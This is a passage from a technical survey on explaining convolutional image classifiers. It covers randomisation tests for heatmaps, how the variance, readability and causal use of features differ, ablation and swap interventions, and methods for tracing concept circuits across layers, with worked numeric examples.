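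For some methods, the result depended on the measure of similarity. When Adebayo and colleagues used random weights, the signs of the integrated gradients map became unrelated to those of the original map, and the rank correlation between the two fell to about zero. But when they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar, and the outline of a bird was still visible. Integrated gradients multiplies the gradients by the image, so the image remains visible in the map even if the gradients are noise.

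To see how Grad-CAM can pass these tests and still fail on the masked network, take the earlier example with activations of 2 and 2 and gradients of 1 and 0. Now replace the later weights with random ones but keep the second position disconnected, so that the gradients become, say, −0.6 and 0:

| Later weights | Average gradient | Grad-CAM map |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.5 | (1, 1) |
| Random | −0.3 | (0, 0) |

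The map changes completely, so Grad-CAM passes. But in both rows it gives the disconnected position the same value as the connected one. The later layers affect the map only through one number per channel, so the map depends on the weights but can't show where the network uses the channel.

EigenCAM's map doesn't use the layers after the grid, so the method fails a randomisation test that randomises only those layers. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues confirmed that maps made from activations alone barely change when the final classifier is randomised, and they consider such maps unsuitable for explaining a particular class.

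A method can also pass the randomisation tests and still produce nearly the same map for every class. *CASE* (2025) reports this for many activation-based methods and notes that the tests compare different networks rather than different classes within one network. People may overlook the problem because the heatmap is laid over the picture. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), Grad-CAM produced a nearly fixed blob for defects on silicon wafers. The maps seemed to vary with the type of defect, mostly because the wafers showed through the blob.

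Similar maps for two classes can both be correct. Suppose a photograph of a husky has two important positions, the fur and the eyes. The fur contributes 5 to both "husky" and "malamute", while the eyes contribute 1 to "husky" and nothing to "malamute". The maps, (5, 1) and (5, 0), are both accurate, but neither explains why the network chose "husky" over "malamute". That depends on the difference, (0, 1), which comes entirely from the eyes, and an ordinary heatmap would barely highlight them. *CASE* corrects for evidence that competing classes share, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review, describes Finer-CAM, a method for finding the regions that separate a class from its closest alternatives.

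## Whether the network uses what a layer encodes

Nicolson and colleagues could detect rulers in the layers of their skin-cancer network but couldn't tell whether rulers influenced its diagnoses. The statement that a layer "represents" rulers can mean any of three things:

- A classifier trained on the layer's activations can tell whether a picture contains a ruler.
- Rulers account for much of the variance in the activations.
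- The activations that encode rulers affect the output.

An explanation of a prediction needs the last of these, but most methods for finding concepts measure one of the other two.

### Readable, prominent and used

Suppose a layer has two activations, 10s and t, where s and t are independent and each is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The network multiplies the first activation by 0.1, the second by 1, and adds them:

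output = 0.1 × 10s + 1 × t = s + t.

Both concepts matter equally to the output. But the first activation has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1, so s accounts for 100/101, or 99%, of the layer's variance. Small changes to the example give other combinations:

| Activations | Output | Concept | Can a linear classifier read it? | Share of variance | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
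| 10s, t | s + t | s | Yes | 99% | Equal to that of t |
| 10s, t | s + t | t | Yes | 1% | Equal to that of s |
| 10s, t | t | s | Yes | 99% | None |
| p, q | p × q | Whether p and q match | In three of four cases at best | 0% | Determines it completely |

In the last row, p and q are also independent, and each is either +1 or −1. Knowing whether they match gives no information about either value alone, so the concept explains none of the variance, even though it is the only thing that affects the output. As an extreme example, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Representation biases* that homomorphic encryption allows any calculation on encrypted data, so a system can use information that no simple classifier could find in its intermediate results.

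Gradients, which TCAV relies on, can mislead in the opposite direction from variance. In the first two rows, the gradient is 0.1 for the first activation and 1 for the second, so the same small step changes the output ten times as much along the second as along the first, although s and t have the same effect over their normal range.

### Why easy features dominate

Trained networks can have the same kind of imbalance. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small fully connected network to report two independent features of a list of 32 binary inputs, using a separate output for each. The easy feature was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether four other inputs contained an odd number of 1s. The network learned both perfectly, and each feature determined one output, so the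 two were equally important.

In the last layer before the outputs, however, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard feature only about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. Even in an untrained network, a linear classifier could read the easy feature from this layer with at least 98% accuracy. An untrained network has not learned to use the feature, so the classifier's high accuracy is not evidence that a network uses it.

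To check that the trained network used both features, Lampinen and colleagues calculated the average difference between activations with and without a feature, then shifted the activations by adding or subtracting a multiple of that difference. This reversed the network's answer about that feature for every input, and changed its answers about the other feature only when the shift was extremely large. Reversing the answer took a smaller shift for the hard feature than for the easy one, so the hard feature's low variance didn't mean it had a weak influence on the output.

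A method that looks for the largest sources of variance can miss the hard feature. When the researchers kept only the layer's top two principal components, the network's output remained perfect on the easy feature but was no better than chance on the hard one. The network needed at least four components to beat chance on the hard feature. Sparse autoencoders can have the same problem because they also minimise squared error. In the example with 10s and t, a dictionary with a single direction can reconstruct 99% of the layer's variance but lose t, which accounts for half the variance of the output.

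One main cause of the imbalance is that networks usually learn simple features first, and the features they learn first tend to explain more of the layer's variance. Training the network on the hard feature before adding the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it. Features present in only 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, perhaps because the network learned them later.

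The other cause is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. For example, to compute "exactly one of X and Y is present", a network can check for "X or Y" and rule out "both", or check separately for "X without Y" and "Y without X". These methods produce different activations, and the feature's final value explains only some of the variance they create. To count the rest, Lampinen and colleagues measured the variance explained by every pattern of the inputs that the hard feature depends on. This alone left a large gap, but the gap vanished when they had also trained the hard feature first. The 5% figure therefore understates how much of the layer is involved in the hard feature, but a user could discover this only by already knowing which inputs the feature depends on.

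### Evidence from convolutional networks

Lampinen and colleagues also trained CNNs to report the colour, texture and shape of objects in artificial images. At the final pooling layer, colour explained the most variance in CNNs without skip connections, while shape explained the most in ResNets, even though both kinds of network learned colour most easily and shape most slowly. Someone who ranked concepts by variance would conclude that one kind relied mainly on colour and the other mainly on shape, although both performed the same task.

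The direction of the bias also depended on the task. When each image contained three objects and the networks had to report the properties of one and compare the other two, both kinds of network represented colour and texture more strongly than shape. Simple properties also explained more variance than comparisons such as "same colour". Most of these differences became very weak one layer later. Users therefore have no simple correction to apply to the variance in a CNN.

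In these experiments, every feature had its own output. In an ordinary classifier, many features contribute to the same class scores, and the network may rely on some more than others. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, studied 10,000 dictionary features from the layer before the classifier in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They defined a feature's complexity as

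complexity = 1 − average readability across layers,

where readability measures how well a linear probe can recover the feature from a layer. A feature that probes can read almost everywhere, such as the green of grass, is simple. One that becomes readable only near the end, such as an ear, is complex.

The network learned simple features earlier in training, and skip connections carried them from early layers to the end. Simple features also tended to affect the network's decisions more. Concentrating on the easiest features may therefore be less misleading in practice than the artificial tasks suggest. But the dictionary was trained to rebuild the activations, so it may have missed complex features with little variance. A feature that matters little on average can also determine the output in a rare but important case.

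### Removing and swapping activations

To test whether a network uses a concept, one can change the activations and run the rest of the network, h, on the result. The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a unit to zero or to its average value. For a direction v of length one, ablation replaces the activations a with

a − (v · a)v.

In the layer with activations 10s and t, setting either activation to zero changes the output s + t by 1, so ablation correctly shows that s and t matter equally. If the output is t alone, setting 10s to zero does not change it.

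Units that respond strongly to a single class may be no more important than less selective units, and perhaps less, contrary to what one might expect. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues in which ablating single units suggested this. Another study confirmed the result for single units but found that selectivity was mildly beneficial when several units were removed together.

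These experiments remove units after training, so they don't show whether the network needed to learn selective units. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos penalized class selectivity during training. The networks performed about as well as those trained without the penalty, and sometimes better. Selectivity for a class isn't the same as selectivity for a concept such as stripes, but the result suggests that a unit whose response is easy to describe may not be important to the network.

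A swap is more specific than an ablation. It replaces part of the activations for one image with the corresponding part from another. If a is the original and a′ comes from the other image, swapping along v gives

a − (v · a)v + (v · a′)v.

If v represents stripes and the network uses stripes to tell zebras from horses, replacing the value of v for a horse image with its value for a zebra image should move the prediction towards "zebra". This is harder to pass by accident than an ablation test, which often checks only whether performance gets worse, because performance can get worse for many reasons.

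### Deleting and inserting concepts

For a dictionary of concepts, *FACE* uses two measures adapted from the deletion and insertion tests for heatmaps, which *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes. Concept deletion removes concepts from the layer one at a time, most important first, and measures the area above the accuracy curve. If removing four concepts in turn lowers accuracy from 100% to 20%, 10%, 0% and 0%, the area is 0.8. If a poorer ranking lowers it to 90%, 80%, 30% and 0%, the area is 0.375. Concept insertion starts with blank activations and measures how quickly accuracy recovers as the concepts return. A higher score is better on both measures.

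*FACE* also proposes a way to learn concepts that score well. Earlier methods such as ICE and CRAFT use non-negative matrix factorisation, which minimises only the reconstruction error. *FACE* adds a penalty for changing the network's predictions:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(h(A) ‖ h(UWᵀ)).

Here A contains the activations, W the concepts and U their strengths. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predicted probabilities differ when h runs on the rebuilt activations instead of the originals. λ sets the weight of this penalty. The results for a ResNet-34 on ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts, were:

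| Method | Reconstruction error | KL divergence | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.484 | 0.908 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.752 | 0.932 |
| *FACE* | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.891 | 0.969 |

The method with the lowest reconstruction error has the worst deletion score, and the one with the highest error has the best. One would expect this if the classifier does not depend on the parts of the activations with the most variance. The difference can be large for individual classes. On images from COCO, another photo dataset, that the original network classified perfectly, accuracy for the class "train" fell to 40% with CRAFT's rebuilt activations but stayed at 100% with *FACE*'s.

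The paper also uses Pinsker's inequality to guarantee that the total difference between the two sets of probabilities is at most √(2 × KL). At a divergence of 0.220, up to 33 percentage points of probability could still move from some classes to others, and at CRAFT's 0.240, up to 35 points could. The guarantee is weak at these values and nearly the same for both methods. It also covers only the rebuilt activations as a whole, not how the method divides them into concepts.

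On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces that the network sorted into four classes, *FACE* had a deletion score of only 0.635, against 0.604 for CRAFT. The paper suggests that the small number of classes makes predictions harder to disrupt. Having few classes also lowers the maximum score. Once every concept is removed, the network gives every image the same label, which is right for a quarter of them if the classes are equally common, so the score can hardly exceed 0.75. Scores from datasets with different numbers of classes therefore aren't comparable.

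### Concepts that are enough for a prediction

Deletion scores rank concepts but don't show which ones are enough for a prediction. *OPTIMUS-Prime* (Hoarau, Zhu and Nguyen, 2026) looks for a set of units that guarantees the predicted class whatever values the other units take. The set must also be minimal, which means that removing any unit from it breaks the guarantee.

Suppose three activations, each between 0 and 1, determine whether a network prefers "zebra" to "horse":

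zebra score − horse score = 4a₁ + 2a₂ − a₃ − 1.

For an image with activations of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the difference is 3.7. To test a set, one fixes its activations and gives the other activations their worst possible values.

| Fixed activations | Worst values of the others | Difference in scores | Guaranteed zebra? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | a₂ = 0, a₃ = 1 | 1.6 | Yes |
| a₂ | a₁ = 0, a₃ = 1 | −0.4 | No |
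| a₃ | a₁ = 0, a₂ = 0 | −1.5 | No |
| a₂ and a₃ | a₁ = 0 | 0.1 | Yes |

Both {a₁} and {a₂, a₃} are minimal, although they share no units. The search starts with all units fixed and releases them one by one as long as the guarantee holds, so the result depends on the order. It ends with {a₂, a₃} if it releases a₁ first, and with {a₁} if it releases a₂ first. A user who sees only one of these sets could easily mistake it for the only reason for the prediction.

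In a CNN that distinguished cats, dogs and birds, the minimal sets contained an average of 354 of the 512 units with the best release order and 434 with an arbitrary one. An explanation with 354 parts is of little use to a person, so Hoarau and colleagues turn it into a heatmap. The sets are large because the guarantee must hold even for combinations of activations that no image would produce. The method also requires a linear final layer and activations with known limits, so Hoarau and colleagues replaced the network's last two layers with a single linear one and used a sigmoid to keep the activations between 0 and 1. With ordinary ReLUs, whose outputs have no upper limit, the method could offer only a statistical guarantee.

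*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) uses named concepts instead of units. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of concepts that preserves the prediction when all others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction. For one picture of a ship, keeping only "harbour" preserved the prediction, while erasing "bay" and "countryside" together changed it.

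They get the concept directions from CLIP's text encoder and use a linear map between CLIP and the network under study. With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, and fully checking even one would require testing every combination of the concepts outside it. To make the search feasible, they assume that restoring an erased concept never turns the network away from its original prediction. They report evidence for this, but a concept that counts against the predicted class could violate the assumption.

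The results depend heavily on how one erases a concept. Canizales and colleagues compared three procedures. Ortho removes the concept's direction while keeping the scores of the other concepts. SpLiCE rewrites the activations as a sum of a few concepts and leaves out the one being erased. LEACE changes the activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from detecting the concept. For cars that a ResNet-18 classified correctly, one search algorithm found an average of 1,602 contrastive explanations per image with Ortho, 167 with LEACE and 56 with SpLiCE. Limits on computing time may account for part of the difference. With VGG-19, SpLiCE often changed the prediction even when it left out no concept, so the researchers dropped it for that network.

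Despite these large numbers, ten or fewer explanations usually covered all the images in a group, and short explanations covered more images than long ones. But some common explanations made little sense. When CLIP itself acted as the classifier, one explanation for ships combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage", and one for fields of annual crops consisted only of "fairy". The classifier may rely on something odd, or the direction labelled "sausage" may represent something else. Erasing a direction can show that it matters, but not that its label is correct. For VGG-19, which had the most implausible explanations, the researchers suspect that the linear map to CLIP is at fault.

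### When an intervention creates unnatural activations

The most common objection to causal tests is that they put the network into states that no image would produce. If a unit is always either 0 or 10, even replacing it with its average of 5 creates a value that never occurs. Setting a channel to zero after a ReLU gives it a normal value, because the channel is zero wherever its pattern is absent. But zero may be very unusual for a channel that detects wheels when every other channel indicates a car.

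Swapping activations between images can also produce unnatural ones, even though every number comes from a real image. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose all the activations for a class lie within a circle of radius 1 around zero, with one image at (1, 0) and another at (0, 1). Copying the first image's first activation into the second gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. The same can happen with any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the activation axes. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural activations with three kinds of intervention on language models.

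Such activations can be harmless. If the next layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, and the intervention adds an unnatural part d with Wd = 0, the layer's output stays the same. They can also produce a false result. Suppose the activations lie in the same circle and the output is

a₁ + 10 × ReLU(a₁ + a₂ − 1.5).

Within the circle, a₁ + a₂ never exceeds 1.41, so the second term is always zero and the output is a₁. After the swap, a₁ + a₂ is 2 and the output rises from 0 to 6. Someone testing whether the first activation raises the score would find a strong effect, but most of it comes from a part of the network that no real image activates.

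Grant and colleagues stress that whether this matters depends on the claim being made. In the example, the swap correctly shows that a₁ raises the output but greatly exaggerates by how much. As a partial remedy, they add a penalty that keeps the altered activations close to natural ones when they learn which directions to swap. In a language model with seven billion parameters, the penalty reduced the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. They call it a first step, and its value for CNNs is untested.

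### When other units compensate

If removing a unit has little effect, the network may still be using it. Suppose unit a normally adds 1 to the output. At least three arrangements can make a look less important than that when it is removed:

| Arrangement | Second unit, b | Output | Intact network (a = 1) | After removing a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | b = 1, regardless of a | The smaller of 1 and a + b | 1 | 1 |
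| Backup | b = ReLU(1 − a) | a + b | 1 | 1 |
| Counterweight | b = −0.6a | a + b | 0.4 | 0 |

The duplicate is always active, while the backup becomes active only when a is removed. The counterweight always opposes a. Removing a eliminates both its contribution of 1 and the counterweight's −0.6, so the output falls by only 0.4. The way b responds to a hasn't changed, but the small drop makes it look as if b had repaired most of the damage.

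Researchers have mostly studied compensation in language models, where they call it self-repair. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) finds that some apparent self-repair comes from counterweights already present in the intact model. It also treats setting a unit to zero and setting it to its average as different doses of the same intervention, so the size of a response has to be judged relative to the dose. It is unclear how common backups and counterweights are in CNNs.

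Redundancy is better documented in simpler networks. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) removed single units and pairs from a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Overall accuracy usually fell, but removing some units had no noticeable effect, and removing others improved recognition of certain digits. *Frivolous Units* (2019) measures redundancy in networks, including large CNNs, by estimating the share of units that can be removed at random before 20% of the predicted labels change.

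Removing units together reveals duplicates and backups that single ablations miss. In the first two rows of the table, removing either unit alone leaves the output at 1, but removing both reduces it to 0. Canizales and colleagues' contrastive explanations can detect this redundancy because they may contain several concepts. But the number of possible groups grows quickly, and a search can include only units or concepts that someone has already identified. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually use methods that favour high variance to choose what to intervene on. A strong intervention on one feature can also overwhelm the contributions of others and make that feature look like the only cause.

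### When a method is tuned to its own test

A drop in accuracy also doesn't show that a removed unit contained evidence for the class. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) discusses cases in which removing a feature inevitably lowers performance, so any method that gives the feature a high score appears faithful. Suppose one activation contains evidence for "zebra" plus the brightness of the picture, and another contains only the brightness. The network subtracts the second from the first to isolate the evidence. Removing the second activation lowers accuracy because the network uses it, although on its own it contains no information about the class.

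Scores become even harder to interpret when a method optimises them. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows that removal-based measures for language models are easy to optimise. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) presents a method for images that directly optimises the pixel versions of insertion and deletion. The paper also measures how the scores change with the way pixels are altered. According to the survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a deliberately wrong heatmap called Fake-CAM can outperform leading methods on existing measures, and rankings of the same methods often differ between measures. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) warns that people can manipulate such evaluations.

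This problem affects *FACE* to some extent. Its penalty keeps the network's predictions intact, and concept deletion and insertion measure the accuracy of those predictions. The researchers also chose λ from a range where both scores were high, using 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet and COCO and 10⁵ for CelebA. This gives *FACE* some built-in advantage over ICE and CRAFT. The result is still meaningful, because preserving predictions is a sensible goal and the earlier methods often failed at it. But the margin in the table probably overstates how much better the concepts are.

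Concept deletion also favors methods that put all the evidence into one concept. If a single direction contained everything typical of rabbits, removing it would destroy accuracy at once and give a nearly perfect score, but the explanation would amount to "it is a rabbit because it looks like a rabbit". *FACE* concentrated importance in fewer concepts than ICE or CRAFT. The paper presents this as making explanations simpler, but it did not test whether people understand the concepts better.

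A test is more convincing when researchers predict the result in advance. Leavitt and Morcos give the example of curve detectors. If single units that detect curves are important, removing one should lower accuracy on round objects in proportion to how selective the unit is. If the network relies more on directions spread over many units, removing such a direction should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit. Removing random directions with the same variance would also help as a comparison, since almost any large enough change to a layer will lower accuracy.

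## Connecting explanations across layers

Removing a unit can show that the network relies on it, but not how earlier layers produce its activation or how later layers use it. Listing the concepts in every layer doesn't show this either. Suppose one layer has units for "wheel", "road" and "fur", and the next has a unit for "car". The lists would be the same whether or not the car unit depended on the road unit, so they can't establish that the network recognises cars from wheels and roads.

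A link between two units has to show that the earlier one changes the later one, in which direction and by how much. Methods measure links by association, gradient or intervention, and the three can disagree. Let w, r and f be the activations of the wheel, road and fur units, each either 0 or 1, and let the car unit be

c = ReLU(2w − f − 1).

Wheels and roads usually appear together in photographs, and fur rarely appears with either. For a picture with a wheel and a road but no fur, c is 1.

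| Earlier unit | Association with the car unit across images | Gradient | Change in c when the unit is set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | Strongly positive | 2 | −1 |
| Road | Strongly positive | 0 | 0 |
| Fur | Negative | −1 | 0 |

Association suggests a link from "road" that doesn't exist. Removal doesn't detect the link from "fur" because this picture contains no fur. The gradient gives the correct direction for all three but overestimates the effect of removing the wheel.

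### Reading circuits from the weights

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made the earliest detailed attempt to connect the layers of a large CNN, studying InceptionV1 mostly by hand. *Zoom In* defines a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. A circuit's nodes are usually single channels, and an edge in a 5×5 convolution is the block of 25 weights between two channels. At each position, the earlier channel excites the later one if the weight is positive and inhibits it if the weight is negative.

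Some channels in an early layer respond to curves of one orientation with a radius of about 60 pixels. They get most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors. The weights from a simple curve detector with the same orientation are strongly positive along the shape of the larger curve, so the later channel adds up short pieces of curve along that shape.

These edges are the network's own weights, so they are close to gradients and are the same for every image. But a weight doesn't show how active the earlier channel is. A weight of 5 from a channel with an activation of 0.01 contributes 0.05, while a weight of 0.1 from a channel with an activation of 10 contributes 1. A more recent method, *EXP-CAM* (2025), therefore combines each weight with the earlier channel's strength on the given image.

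Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that the channels detect curves. Four concern the channels alone, such as their responses to artificial curves and rotated photographs. The other three concern the circuit: the weights form a recognisable procedure for detecting curves, later channels use the curve detectors to recognise circles and spirals, and weights set by hand can reproduce the behaviour. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) describe such a network in *Curve Circuits*. It responded to artificial curves much as InceptionV1 does across a range of radii and orientations. This is a demanding test, because someone who had misread the weights would probably have built a network that behaved differently. But the copy handles colours and textures poorly, so the procedure is only part of what the original channels compute.

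Olah and colleagues acknowledge that they also don't understand the role of many small weights. Where a branch has two convolutions in a row, they multiply the weights together and ignore the ReLU in between. Polysemantic channels are a bigger obstacle. If a channel with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the edge between them stands for 25 possible connections. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah therefore makes understanding all the neurons the first step, because the weights can't be interpreted without that understanding. Some nodes may also be missing, because Gorton found curve features in InceptionV1 that no single channel represents.

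### Passing relevance through chosen channels

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) automates the tracing for one image at a time. Its method, CRP, adds a filter to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). At a chosen layer, it keeps the relevance of the selected channels, sets the rest to zero, and continues backwards. For example, if the prediction "dog" has a relevance of 10, of which 6 belongs to a "fur" channel and 4 to an "eye" channel, CRP explains "fur" by passing back only the 6. It divides this among the inputs in proportion to their contributions, as in basic LRP. If channels for threads, brown and edges contribute 3, 2 and −1 to the fur channel, they receive 4.5, 3 and −1.5. Summed over all positions, these relevances are the weights of the links between channels. Continuing to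 the pixels gives a heatmap of where fur contributed to "dog".

Achtibat and colleagues traced the relevance of a VGG-16 channel they call "animal on branch" for a photograph of a bee-eater, a colourful bird. The relevance came mainly from channels for horizontal wood, knobby brown shapes and colourful feathers. With this proportional rule, a unit's relevance in a ReLU network equals its activation times its gradient, so the edges are based on gradients. Other propagation rules would give different edges.

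The researchers tested CRP on a photograph of a safe with a watermark. They identified the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark and set them to zero one after another. These channels had helped the prediction but were not decisive. One was also relevant to "whistle", "mop" and other classes whose pictures carry similar watermarks, and it had legitimate uses such as detecting a puma's whiskers.

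The second test was a user study with 25 people per method. The researchers trained one network to rely on a black border around the image and another not to, then asked participants whether the border had affected the prediction.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| CRP | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

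Participants found CRP the least clear of the five methods tested, although it helped them most. The study is evidence that CRP's heatmaps and example images are useful, but neither test checked the links between channels.

People also have to name the channels. In *LLEXICORP*, Kůr, Bajger and colleagues (2025) used a language model to do this and to summarize the explanation, then asked 21 volunteers to rate the results. For a picture of a cheeseburger, one relevant channel seemed to represent parallel wooden sticks and was active on the French fries. The language model's explanation was that fries often accompany cheeseburgers, which is plausible but comes from general knowledge rather than the network's weights.

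### The Visual Concept Connectome

Single channels can be poor units, so Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024), in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, use directions instead. They build a graph for one class from 50 images:

1. Starting at the last chosen layer, they divide each image into segments with similar activations, then divide those segments further at each earlier layer.
2. They blank out everything except one segment, run it through the network and average each channel over the grid. Clustering these averages gives the nodes, and the centre of a cluster represents a concept.
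3. For each earlier concept, they train a CAV to separate its segments from random images. The edge to a later concept is the share of the later concept's segments for which a small step along this CAV moves the later activations closer to the later concept's centre.

The edge is therefore a TCAV score with a later concept in place of the class, and it measures the sign of a gradient. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, since the derivative of a distance is negative when the distance shrinks.)

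Measuring the distance to a centre can hide one concept's effect on another. Suppose the later layer has one dimension, and a concept's four segments lie at 2, 2.5, 3.5 and 4, so that the centre is 3. A step along "wheel" that raises all four brings the first two closer to the centre and moves the other two away. The edge is therefore 0.5, the same as for a random direction, even though "wheel" strengthens the later concept for all four segments.

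In ResNet-50, edge weights averaged 0.41, 0.55 and 0.48 between successive stages, and 0.92 from the last stage to the class. Kowal and colleagues interpret the jump as a stronger contribution from the final layers. But a change of measure may explain much of it, because the last edges are ordinary TCAV scores, and a single CAV at that layer can only score 0 or 1.

To validate the nodes, they subtracted one randomly chosen concept at each of four layers, for 50 ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, so the concepts matter to the predictions. To validate the edges, they averaged the weights along all paths from a concept to the class and compared the result with the class scores of the concept's segments. The two were positively correlated in all the networks they report. But every path ends in a TCAV score for the class, which could produce the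 correlation even if the earlier edges were meaningless. Averaging also hides weak links. For example, a path with weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9 averages 0.77, although its middle link shows no consistent effect.

The graphs may still suggest where an error began. When ResNet-50 classified a tricycle as a rickshaw, most segments of the image were closer to concepts from the rickshaw graph. The collapsible hood matched rickshaw concepts from the second stage onwards, while the wheel and handlebars matched tricycle concepts.

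### ConceptFlow and its transition matrix

*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a fixed list of human concepts. Each node is a concept at a particular filter. To score a node, the method combines each input image with a picture of the pattern the filter has learned, runs the result through the network, and uses an attention module to rate every concept on the list.

For two filters in adjacent layers, let Pᵢⱼ be the absolute rank correlation, across images, between the score of concept i at the first filter and that of concept j at the second. Dividing each row by its sum gives the transition matrix:

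Tᵢⱼ = Pᵢⱼ / Σₜ Pᵢₜ,

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. If "vertical stroke" has correlations of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 with "curve", "cornered shape" and "digit 7", the row is 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3. Correlations of 0.01, 0.06 and 0.03 would give the same row, and so would a correlation of −0.6 instead of 0.6. The matrix thus discards both the strength of the links and their sign.

Mu and colleagues describe the entries as probabilities that one concept turns into another, but the entries measure only association. The calculation does not use the weight between the two filters. Both filters' scores also come from the same input images and the same final layers, so they can rise and fall together even if neither filter influences the other. The paper's proof of "faithfulness" shows only that each concept is among the highest-scoring at its filter.

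Channels associated with the same concept can also affect predictions differently. Achtibat and colleagues found several channels in a VGG-16 that all responded to buttons. For a remote control, the channels for round buttons counted in favour of the prediction and a channel for keyboard keys counted against it. For a laptop, these effects were nearly reversed.

Mu and colleagues tested their links by intervention. They used a three-layer network that sorts handwritten digits into even and odd, and a five-layer network that sorts animals into carnivores and herbivores. They set the weights between filters with strongly correlated concepts to zero and compared the damage with that from removing other connections.

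In the digit network, accuracy fell from 99.6% to about 50%, which is chance, after Mu and colleagues removed roughly 30% of the connections, choosing those with strong correlations. When they instead removed connections without strong correlations, accuracy was still around 60% after nearly 95% were gone. This is good evidence that the strongly correlated connections matter. In the animal network, accuracy fell to about 40%, compared with 60% for other kinds of pruning, and they conclude that the removal destroyed essential semantic structure. But the classes are split 60 to 40, so a ruined network that always gives the same answer scores 60% or 40% depending on the answer, and the lower figure need not mean more damage.

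The most common links ran in both directions between simple and complex concepts. Mu and colleagues suggest that the two levels refine each other. But these networks pass signals only forwards, and correlation has no direction, so we would expect the method itself to produce two-way links.

### Testing a link by intervention

Here is how the four approaches compare:

| Approach | Node | What an edge measures | Main test |
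|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits in InceptionV1 | Usually a channel | Weight | Rebuilding curve detectors by hand |
| CRP | Channel | Relevance, based on gradients | Removing channels; user study |
| VCC | Cluster of segments | Share of positive gradients | Removing concepts; correlation with class scores |
| ConceptFlow | Concept at a filter | Correlation | Removing connections |

The removal tests for the three automated methods measured the effect on the prediction, not on the later unit. If removing the link from "wheel" to "car" lowers accuracy, the link matters, but it may carry information about something other than wheels.

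Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, use intervention to choose a circuit's edges, though so far only in vision transformers. They take a photograph and a second version in which an image generator has painted over the object. Edges in the candidate circuit carry activations from the original, and all other edges carry activations from the altered version. If switching an edge to the altered activations hardly changes the class score, they permanently remove it from the circuit.

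Suppose a unit receives 3 and 2 from two earlier units on the original image, and 1 and 2 on the altered version. Replacing the first link's original value with its altered one lowers the unit's input from 5 to 3. Doing the same for the second link changes nothing, so that link carries no information about the object even though it contributes 2. This method tests each link separately, which removing a whole channel cannot do, but it doesn't show which concept a link carries.

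### What gets lost between the layers

Small errors add up along a path. If each link is 90% likely to be right and the errors are independent, a path of five links is right 59% of the time, and a path with one link for each of ResNet-50's sixteen blocks is right only 19% of the time. Omissions also add up. If a graph shows only the two strongest inputs to each unit and these carry 60% of the relevance, the graph accounts for 13% of the relevance after four steps back. Links between CAVs can also be wrong because vectors with the same label can represent different things in different layers.

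Skip connections make it harder to interpret a link. A ResNet block outputs a + F(a), so a "wheel" activation of 5 may leave the block as 5.1. A graph would show a strong link from "wheel" to "wheel", although the block has mostly copied its input. If the nodes are the convolutions F instead, a signal can skip several of them. In the third stage of ResNet-50, which has six blocks, a simple chain from the stage's input has six links, but there are 21 if every block can also receive that input and the output of every earlier block directly. Żukowska and colleagues include such links in transformers, where their number grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

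The graphs quickly become too large to read. Kowal and colleagues needed 15 minutes to build a graph of four layers and 36 hours to build one of every layer, with up to about 20 concepts per layer. Graphs of channels are far larger. The four stages of ResNet-101 end in 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 channels, which allows about 2.75 million links between successive stages. A circuit that kept a third of the channels in each stage would still have about 300,000 links.

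Even that graph would not distinguish a unit that needs both "wheel" and "window" from one that needs only either of them, because both units would have positive links from "wheel" and "window". *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) uses directed simplicial complexes, which can also represent joint relations among three or more neurons. These complexes describe more of the computation than the graph does but are even harder to read.

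### Circuits that depend on the images

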